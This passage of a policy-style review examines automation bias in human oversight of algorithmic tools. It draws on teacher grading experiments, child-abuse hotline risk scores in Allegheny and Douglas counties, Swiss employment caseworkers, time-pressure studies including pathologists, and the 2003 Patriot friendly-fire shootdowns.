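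EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed for fairness as one that was. The professionals followed both AIs at a similarly low rate, so this is weak evidence of blind deference. The summary calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes and clear guidelines on when to override the AI, which the professionals also asked for in follow-up interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its rules.

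Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. That alone does not demonstrate selective adherence, because someone who ignores the AI will also agree with it whenever their preferences match its recommendations. The comparison with people deciding alone is more informative. It shows that participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without an AI, so the AI neither removed nor amplified their prejudices.

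### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

The Dutch experiments recorded only whether participants followed the advice, so they could not detect partial influence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) measured partial influence using marks out of ten. In their experiment, which they preregistered by publishing their plan in advance, 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work in their own subject.

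The work came with a suggested mark of 5, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct part, which deserved 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient. The teachers gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

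| Suggested mark | Average remaining error, human label | Average remaining error, AI label | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label had no significant effect, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues found stronger evidence of a real asymmetry when they analysed all the teachers together, as the two effects also differed significantly in that analysis.

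The label mattered less than the suggestion itself. Even when a harsh mark was labelled as a human colleague's, teachers left almost half of the original three-point error uncorrected on average. Lenient marks left larger errors under both labels, so teachers were not generally worse at correcting harsh marks. Some of this error might have appeared without any suggestion, since teachers may not give one mark out of five for each correct part and may be kind to weak students.

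The teachers viewed AI grading unfavourably on average, so general enthusiasm for AI does not explain its influence on harsh marks. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Polish job counsellors likewise criticised their profiling tool but rarely overrode it.

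Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent and accountable. They estimate that perceived ability explains about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility about 47%. These shares total more than 100%, so they must overlap. The explanation also conflicts with the teachers' ratings. Teachers rated the AI less able than a human colleague in both situations, although the gap was smaller for harsh marks. If perceived ability had determined how much they deferred, they should have deferred less to the AI than to a colleague. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

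The effect was largest, at between 0.44 and 0.53 points, among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, were confident with technology or worked in the humanities. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that staff who know technology well will supervise it better.

The Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm less than they followed an expert, while the Greek teachers gave a harsh mark more weight when it came from an AI than from a colleague. Harshness alone cannot explain this difference, because the Dutch scores were also unfavourable to the person concerned. The childcare scandal may explain part of it. The answer format may also matter. A Greek teacher who raised the AI's 5 to a 7 had overridden it but was still influenced by it, and a yes-or-no choice would have recorded only the override.

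### Why crowd workers defer more than experts

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people recruited online to do unfamiliar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their advice. Nine of these studies found automation bias and four did not.

All four that found none tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of those that found it used workers from Amazon's online marketplace, for example to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Three studies of experts on familiar tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker. (These groups add up to ten, so the review probably counts one study twice.)

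Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers have little reason to review advice properly, because they earn more by finishing quickly, know little about the subject and bear no consequences for a mistake. The decision rule set out earlier predicts that anyone with so little at stake will neglect the review. Experts also find errors with less effort, because they know what a normal case looks like.

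Thirteen studies are too few to establish this, especially since they differed in other ways. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and may itself increase reliance on advice.

If incentives explain the contrast, expertise will not always stop officials from following advice too readily. A counsellor with five minutes per client, a target to meet and no feedback on mistakes has some of the same reasons to accept advice as a crowd worker, and little opportunity to use their better knowledge of the job.

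Experts can also give algorithmic advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists did this with AI predictions, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. The police example above made the same assumption of independence. If the officer and the software rely on much the same crime reports, their agreement should raise the officer's confidence to less than 84%.

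A person can rely on AI both too little and too much in the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight but put in less effort when the AI was confident. Underweighting the predictions wastes good advice, and putting in less effort means that people notice less of what the AI has missed. The result also complicates the contrast between crowd workers and experts, because underweighting AI is not confined to professionals.

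In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point were much less likely than members of the public to change their answers after receiving advice. The cadets responded to how confident the advice was, but not significantly to whether it came from an AI or a human analyst. Their training may explain this, though the experiment did not test it, and a low rate of switching could also reflect stubbornness.

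### What a single hypothetical case leaves out

The Dutch and Greek experiments gave participants the evidence they needed to reject the advice, so the studies tested whether people act on contrary evidence, but not whether they look for it. In an office, that evidence may be on page 40 of a file or in another database, and an official who accepts the recommendation may never find it. Skitka's NASA experiment was a better test of whether people look for evidence, because students with an automated aid missed events they could have seen on their gauges.

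A single case also gives people no chance to learn from the software's record. An official may stop checking after 50 correct recommendations and miss an error in the 51st, or stop trusting the tool after several obvious errors. Megalokonomou, a researcher on the Greek experiment, notes that real grading involves repeated use of AI. Even the 12 choices in the Commission's experiment gave participants little opportunity to learn how good the AI was, and in interviews they complained about the lack of feedback.

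Also, nobody was waiting for the participants to finish. Goulas and colleagues point out that time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on AI or prompt stronger independent judgement. Experiments with deadlines address part of this question.

Participants also had little to fear from a wrong answer, since nobody would lose a job or a benefit and no supervisor or journalist would ask why someone had ignored the software. Fear of blame can push officials towards a recommendation or away from it, so experiments without that fear could overestimate or underestimate how readily officials follow algorithmic advice.

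Finally, rejecting the advice took about as much work as accepting it. The Greek teachers typed a number either way. They did not have to choose a reason from a menu, as Home Office caseworkers do, or justify themselves in writing to a ministry, as Polish counsellors did. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to advice under neutral choice architecture, which is rare in the agencies that use these tools.

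Adding a laborious rejection screen to an online experiment would not fully solve this. Participants with nothing at stake have little reason to do the extra work, so the experiment could greatly exaggerate the screen's effect.

A more realistic test would use serving officials and closed cases from their own agency. Each official might review 60 files in a working day, including six with recommendations that a panel of experienced colleagues had judged to be wrong. The agency could require half of the officials to write reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and compare how many wrong recommendations each group caught. With 100 officials in each group, the comparison would cover 1,200 reviews of wrong recommendations. The test would still not show how the prospect of blame affects decisions, unless the officials expected someone to check their work.

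Trials in working agencies keep most of these conditions, and two recent ones suggest that staff do not simply follow a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that child protection workers used predictions without following them mechanically. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) found that employment caseworkers changed their behaviour in ways the designers had not intended.

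## Child welfare and employment caseworkers who kept their own judgement

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its child-abuse hotline workers a risk score for the families reported to them. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, so researchers could study how workers responded to an algorithm's mistakes. The experiments with misleading advice had done the same, but these were real cases in which a wrong decision could leave a child in danger.

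### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Hotline workers decide which calls the county should investigate. They hear the allegation and can search the family's records, which hold hundreds of pieces of information. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screen with a red, yellow and green thermometer.

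In the first version of the tool, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. For most calls this was only a prediction, but if a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in". This was in effect a recommendation to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval only if they wanted to reject it.

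The fault made some database queries return zero instead of the real figure, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. They did not need to notice the scoring fault to do this, because a worker who opened the records and found several earlier investigations had a reason to act whatever the score was.

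Allegheny's workers investigated 66% of flagged calls, so they overrode about a third of the flags, even though this required a supervisor's approval. When the flag was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. Polish job counsellors overrode their tool far less often, although they only had to type a justification.

### Did workers recognise the mistaken flags?

De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the gap between 66% and 57% as evidence that workers could spot mistaken flags. But the same researchers later used a better measure of the flag's effect, comparing mistakenly flagged calls with similar unflagged calls (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Workers seemed to investigate the flagged calls more often, and those investigations led to help for the family less often. This suggests that the flag caused some commission errors.

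Neither result is firm, because the later analysis included only 41 mistakenly flagged calls. With so few cases, a figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger. Workers investigated these calls more often than calls with the same correct score and no error, and the investigations were more likely to lead to services for the family. However, the fault did not affect calls at random. The affected families may have been at higher risk in ways that even the correct score missed, which would make workers look better at correcting errors than they were. The results still show that workers did not follow the score blindly.

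The tool did influence decisions. Among calls that qualified for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The share also rose among calls where the fault had hidden the flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers still saw fairly high scores for most of these calls, and that the tool may have made them pay more attention to family history in general.

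De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the correct records, and that many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) supports the second point, finding that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. Closer agreement is not necessarily worse, since most scores were right. But staff turnover in this work is high, so fewer and fewer workers will have experience of screening without the tool.

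Workers also had good reason to treat a high score with caution, because it could mean only that someone was likely to call again. Such a score did not necessarily point to serious abuse or neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. The county later dropped the prediction of further calls.

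### A score that arrived after the discussion

The Allegheny data record what workers decided but not why. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions from 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers reviewed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county had randomly given some teams access to a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years.

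The teams averaged about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed what to do. Those with access to the score looked at it only after this discussion, and were supposed to consider it before making a final decision.

Because of this order, the team started from its own view, and the score mattered only if the team reopened a discussion it had just finished because of it. Home Office caseworkers, by contrast, start from the software's proposal and have to find a reason to reject it.

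Caseworkers paid attention mainly to very high and very low scores. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which might have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the score. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a mid-range score gave them no reason to prefer either option.

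When a score agreed with their view, the teams accepted it and moved on. When it did not, they usually explained it away. Eiermann and colleagues group their reasons into three kinds:

- **Too much weight on history.** One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.
- **Too much weight on particular risk factors.** Caseworkers suspected that any mention of alcohol raised the score, even when a parent's drinking posed no current danger to the child.
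- **Missing context.** The tool could not read the new allegation or judge whether the person reporting it was trustworthy. In four cases, caseworkers noted that a social worker or substance abuse counsellor was already involved.

Many of these objections were reasonable, since the tool did not use the new allegation. Others rested on guesses about how it worked. For example, caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record affected the score, but the model did not include criminal records. They also never questioned scores that matched their own view, although the same model, with the same weaknesses, produced them. With this form of selective adherence, a team can keep its own judgement without really testing it.

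Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16, because it could not rule out that the child's cuts were deliberate. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child.

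Scores and decisions had no significant association across the sample, but this is limited evidence that caseworkers decided independently of the score. If caseworkers and the model had both been good at judging the same risk, their conclusions would have tended to agree even if nobody had looked at the score. Either they were judging different things or the sample was too small to show the connection. The estimate is imprecise, and a score 10 points higher could have gone with anything from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation.

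The caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them, and the tool was new. They also had some fear of blame. One team decided not to investigate but worried that a supervisor might reverse the decision "because of the score". A larger trial in the same county found that teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, so the scores may have had a small effect that is hard to see in 207 discussions.

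### What social workers say about their own deference

*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews with 13 children's services practitioners about three tools in the US and the UK. Nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgement, five described ignoring the output and one seemed to defer to it. Some practitioners fell into more than one group.

Caseworkers who combined the tool's recommendations with their own judgement generally understood what data it used, accepted that people make mistakes and found the tool useful. Several had been able to suggest improvements. Those who ignored the tool tended to lack these things, and some had seen it fail. One had visited a school about a child the tool had marked as high risk and learned that the child had died.

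Both groups also judged the tools partly by whether the results matched their expectations. As in Douglas County, this gives people little reason to question a tool that repeats their own mistakes.

Only one of the 13 practitioners seemed to defer, but this is weak evidence about how often people defer, because five of the 13 were not using their tool at the time and could only predict what they would do. The answers of the practitioner who seemed to defer also show why self-reports are unreliable. She said that even five risk flags would not guide her decision, but when Snow described a case in which she had met a child with five flags and had no concerns, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow notes that this could be caution rather than trust in the tool, since nobody in the study described dropping a case they were worried about because of a low score.

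### Extra help for the wrong job seekers

Employment caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg also kept control of their decisions, but a software prediction changed how they worked. Arni and Körtner studied 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. After a first meeting, the caseworker recorded impressions of the client, such as motivation and the quality of job applications, and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The software then made its own prediction from these answers and official records.

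The agency wanted caseworkers to give more early support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients, so Arni and Körtner could compare how the same caseworker treated clients with and without it.

When the software predicted 90 days or less, seeing the prediction made caseworkers about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. Predictions of more than 90 days made little difference on average. The table combines Arni and Körtner's estimates to show how the effect also depended on the caseworker's own expectation.

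| Software's prediction | Caseworker expected up to 90 days | Caseworker expected 91–180 days | Caseworker expected over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| 91–180 days | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
| Over 180 days | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

*Change in the chance of a second meeting within 30 days, in percentage points, when the caseworker saw the prediction.*

The individual figures are uncertain, but early meetings increased most when the software and the caseworker both expected a short spell of unemployment. They became less common when both expected a medium spell. Caseworkers with full diaries may have moved time from the second group of jobseekers to the first.

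Arni and Körtner attribute the increase to fear of blame. Without a prediction, a caseworker can say that a client who stays unemployed was a hard case. If the software predicted 60 days of unemployment, that excuse is less convincing, so the caseworker works harder to meet the prediction. In Kentucky, by contrast, a recommendation gave judges an excuse for a bad outcome.

This explanation assumes that supervisors considered the predictions when they judged caseworkers, which the experiment did not measure. A simpler explanation is that caseworkers may prefer clients who are easy to place, as some Polish counsellors did. Arni and Körtner reply that caseworkers who saw no prediction did not hold more early meetings with clients they expected to find work quickly. But a prediction that matches a caseworker's own expectation may make the caseworker more certain that a client is easy to place,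 and the experiment did not measure certainty.

The software also predicted poorly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Caseworkers were therefore right not to rely on it as a forecast. Seeing its predictions changed their later estimates only modestly, but it still changed their meetings.

The extra attention seems to have helped the people who received it. Job seekers predicted to be unemployed for a short time were about 6.6 percentage points more likely to find work within three months when their caseworker saw the prediction, with no sign of lower pay afterwards. There was no measurable benefit for people predicted to be unemployed for a long time, whom the agency had meant to help.

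### What these workplaces had in common

Grimon and Mills's trial adds another child protection agency, where teams could consult a score before deciding which families to investigate.

| Setting | What the software provided | Other evidence | Who decided | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Score, plus a flag on the highest-risk calls | The call and full records | One worker, with a supervisor's approval to reject a flag | Not reported |
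| Douglas County | Score, seen after discussion | The new allegation, past cases and court records | A team | About 12 minutes |
| Grimon and Mills's trial | Optional score | The new allegation and past records | A team of about five | Minutes |
| Fribourg | Predicted length of unemployment | An interview | One caseworker | Repeated meetings |

In all four settings, staff had important information that the software lacked, and some of it came to them in the normal course of their work. For example, a hotline worker has just heard the allegation, and a caseworker has just met the client. The software also mostly gave a prediction and left the decision open. The main exception was Allegheny's flag, the only feature that produced any sign of automation bias among the hotline workers there.

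Discussing reports with colleagues may also help, since someone has to explain aloud why the score should or should not matter. But it cannot be essential, because Allegheny's workers departed from scores without a team. The role of time is harder to judge because none of these studies varied the time available. Douglas County's 12 minutes per report is more than twice as long as the average Polish interview, but the jobs differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Eiermann and colleagues say their findings might not hold where staff must decide much faster.

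### Were decisions better when staff departed from the score?

In Allegheny, the best evidence again comes from scores that were too low. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. If workers had followed the score more closely, they would have missed some of these families. But these figures cover only the calls that workers chose to investigate, and nobody knows how many children came to harm after a worker overrode a flag and closed the case.

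Workers' judgement also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than it would have been under the tool's scores alone. Fogliato and colleagues report that workers using the tool investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If they had investigated the same number of calls strictly by score, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. The gap was also nine points before the tool was introduced, so workers were probably continuing their earlier practice rather than correcting the algorithm.

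Grimon and Mills provide stronger evidence because they measured harm to children with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. In their trial of 4,681 cases, giving teams access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The teams used information beyond the score to shift investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores.

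This is possible because a risk score doesn't measure how much an investigation would help. A child with a score of 19 may already have a social worker, so another investigation would add little, while a child with a score of 8 may be in new danger because a violent adult has just moved in. The teams' notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to such changes, perhaps by saving them some of the work of piecing together the family's history.

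The trial randomly assigned access to the score, so it shows that teams did better with the score than without it. It had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead used the data to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. They also concluded that requiring an investigation above a certain score would not have helped.

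Such a threshold had better results in Allegheny. Once the tool was in use, workers investigated more of the highest-risk calls, and Fogliato and colleagues found that these investigations led to services at least as often as earlier investigations at similar levels of risk. But workers could still close flagged cases with a supervisor's approval, and they closed about a third of them.

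## Review under deadlines: laboratory tasks, pathology and air defence

Caseworkers' offices differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of time pressure. Experiments can isolate it by giving people different amounts of time for the same task. Most use an on-screen countdown, which is only one form of time pressure.

Suppose an official has ten files and one hour. A *deadline per case* allows at most six minutes for each file, so time saved on an easy file cannot go to a hard one. A *queue* lets the official spend 24 minutes on a doubtful file and four on each of the others, although each extra minute keeps other applicants waiting. A *speed target* of ten files an hour adds a reward for meeting it or a penalty for missing it, so the official also has reason to pick easy files and avoid decisions that take long to write up.

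The experiments in this section all put a deadline on each case. None compares a long queue with a short one, or a speed target with no target.

### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct one that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so on its own it would have averaged 0.70.

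Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation, with a short explanation, alongside the puzzle. A third group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A fourth group got a random mixture of all three arrangements.

To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen. One counted down the whole session, and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out. Participants could keep working after that, so the deadline was soft. Participants with and without clocks had the same queue and the same goal of solving as many puzzles as possible, and the best performer in each condition won $3, so the experiment tests only the effect of the clocks.

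In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Flawed advice followed, no clocks | Flawed advice followed, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
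| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

*Flawed advice means a wrong or second-best medicine.*

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice alongside the puzzle followed 59% of the flawed recommendations, up from 41% without time pressure. Their scores hardly changed, because they also followed more of the AI's good advice. They outscored the AI by 0.07 without time pressure and by 0.04 with it. That decline is within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect when people catch fewer mistakes.

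An agency that measured only accuracy and speed would have been pleased with this result, because decisions were nearly as good and took about half the time. The weaker checking would cause problems only if the software got worse, for instance after a change in the law or in the mix of applicants.

Requiring people to answer first limited the copying but added 14 seconds per puzzle when the puzzles were timed. A manager trying to clear a backlog could easily see that step as a waste of time.

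In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, copying was not significantly more common with clocks (56%) than without (51%). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a clock kept working quickly after it was removed. In the blocks without clocks, this group averaged 48 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 seconds for people in the main experiment who had never seen a clock.

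If officials form the same habit, clearing a backlog will not be enough to restore careful review. The experiment followed people for only 20 minutes, so it is weak evidence about workplace habits.

### People who over-rely and people who don't

Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they followed flawed advice. The half who followed it less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, whether or not there was a clock. The other half generally did no better than the AI alone.

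Some of this is true by construction, because following flawed advice lowers the score. A better test was to sort people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compare their scores in the last ten. The pattern was much the same, so over-reliance seems to be a fairly stable habit, at least within one session. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would over-rely on the advice.

The two groups also seemed to need different help. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers scored about 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about equally accurate either way, but faster when the advice came with the puzzle. This comparison uses only the people who received a mixture of arrangements, probably fewer than 30 in each group, so the result needs further research. If it is confirmed, an agency that slowed down all its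 reviewers would delay those who don't over-rely on advice, with little or no gain in their accuracy.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance on software. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less.

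One explanation that fits both results is that people who run out of time tend to keep the answer already in front of them, whether it is their own answer that they have committed to or a software recommendation that was on the screen from the start. Time pressure would then strengthen the default, which in most of the agencies described so far is the software's answer.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per slide

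Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the tissue sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If the share is below that level and the pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then did the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a working model, did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown, after which the screen restricted what the expert could do, making the deadline stricter than in the puzzle experiment.

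The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. As with the puzzles, the deadline seemed to reduce accuracy less for people who had an AI, although in this experiment the difference could be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues found that in 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert had moved across the 25% line to agree with the AI. The expert went from wrong to right in 29 of these cases and from right to wrong in 38. They counted those 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted assessments, as automation bias.

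The 7% is a share of all assessments, including many in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. The rate must be higher among assessments in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. If these made up a fifth of the total, for example, the experts would have given way in about a third of them.

This happened in 19 of the 280 assessments with a countdown and 19 of the 280 without. With so few cases, the data are also compatible with the countdown raising the rate from 7% to about 11%.

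The mistakes were larger under the deadline. In the 19 cases with a countdown, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but they did not test this difference statistically. The errors varied so much from case to case that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

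There is firmer evidence that experts gave the AI more weight when they had less time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate model, an AI estimate that was 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. These changes are small, and it is sensible to give roughly equal weight to two independent opinions of similar quality.

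No control group assessed the images twice without the AI, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed to any of these figures. Experts are known to disagree a great deal about tumour cell percentages, and some of the 38 experts' reversals might have happened on a second look at the same image even without an AI estimate. A second unaided estimate might also have moved closer to the AI's simply because both were closer to the truth than the first.

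More experienced experts relied on the AI less. That protected them from its errors but could also have made them ignore good advice.

### Patriot's two modes

In air defence, any review must finish before the approaching missile arrives. The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to detect and identify objects in the air and a computer control station to manage the launch of its own missiles, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

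*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of operating the Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A person can prevent a launch in either mode, so the main difference is the default, which is what happens if nobody does anything.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. According to him, Patriot's engineers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and misidentifications are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

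In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Such engagements are too fast and complex for an operator to control each step, so crews switched the system to automatic mode. After the war, the Army grew confident in the system, cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people.

Hawley does not say how many seconds a crew had to decide. Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The minute is a figure of speech. Crews struggled to stay alert when nothing was happening, and then had the separate problem of working out what was going on in very little time.

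### The aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the unit to fire in self-defence.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the units below were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

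The standby rule added friction in the right place, between the software's recommendation and the launch. It failed because the officer did not know, or forgot in the rush, that this step was now the decision to fire. Office staff can make the same mistake if they think a click prepares a case when it actually approves it. The F-18 case is therefore a poor example of trusting a recommendation too much, since the officer had not yet meant to accept one.

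The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, identified three main failings in the 2003 incidents:

- **Identification.** The equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- **Isolation.** Patriot units received too little information from other air defence systems, and some had weak links even to their own headquarters.
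- **Automation.** The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The board considered the automatic approach suitable for heavy missile attacks, which Patriot units did not face in Iraq. They engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. If the system had misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Similarly, when a benefit office screens thousands of honest claimants to find a few frauds, even a low error rate can make a large share of its fraud alerts false.

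Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a proportion the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine enemy missiles caused damage or casualties.

The Army had recognised some of these problems within months. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a briefing that recommended running the systems manually and admitted that identification had been weak in past tests.

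An Army board of inquiry also recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order in the F-18 case, because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because, in his view, the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the training relied too much on rote drills and included too few difficult cases. He had warned about automatic operation in 1992, so he had a personal stake in this explanation, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

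After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before approval did. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's identifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the crew's formal authority.

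### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against similar threats. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Aegis with Patriot to show that two organisations can use similar technology very differently. CSET attributes the difference to doctrine, operating procedures, training and certification.

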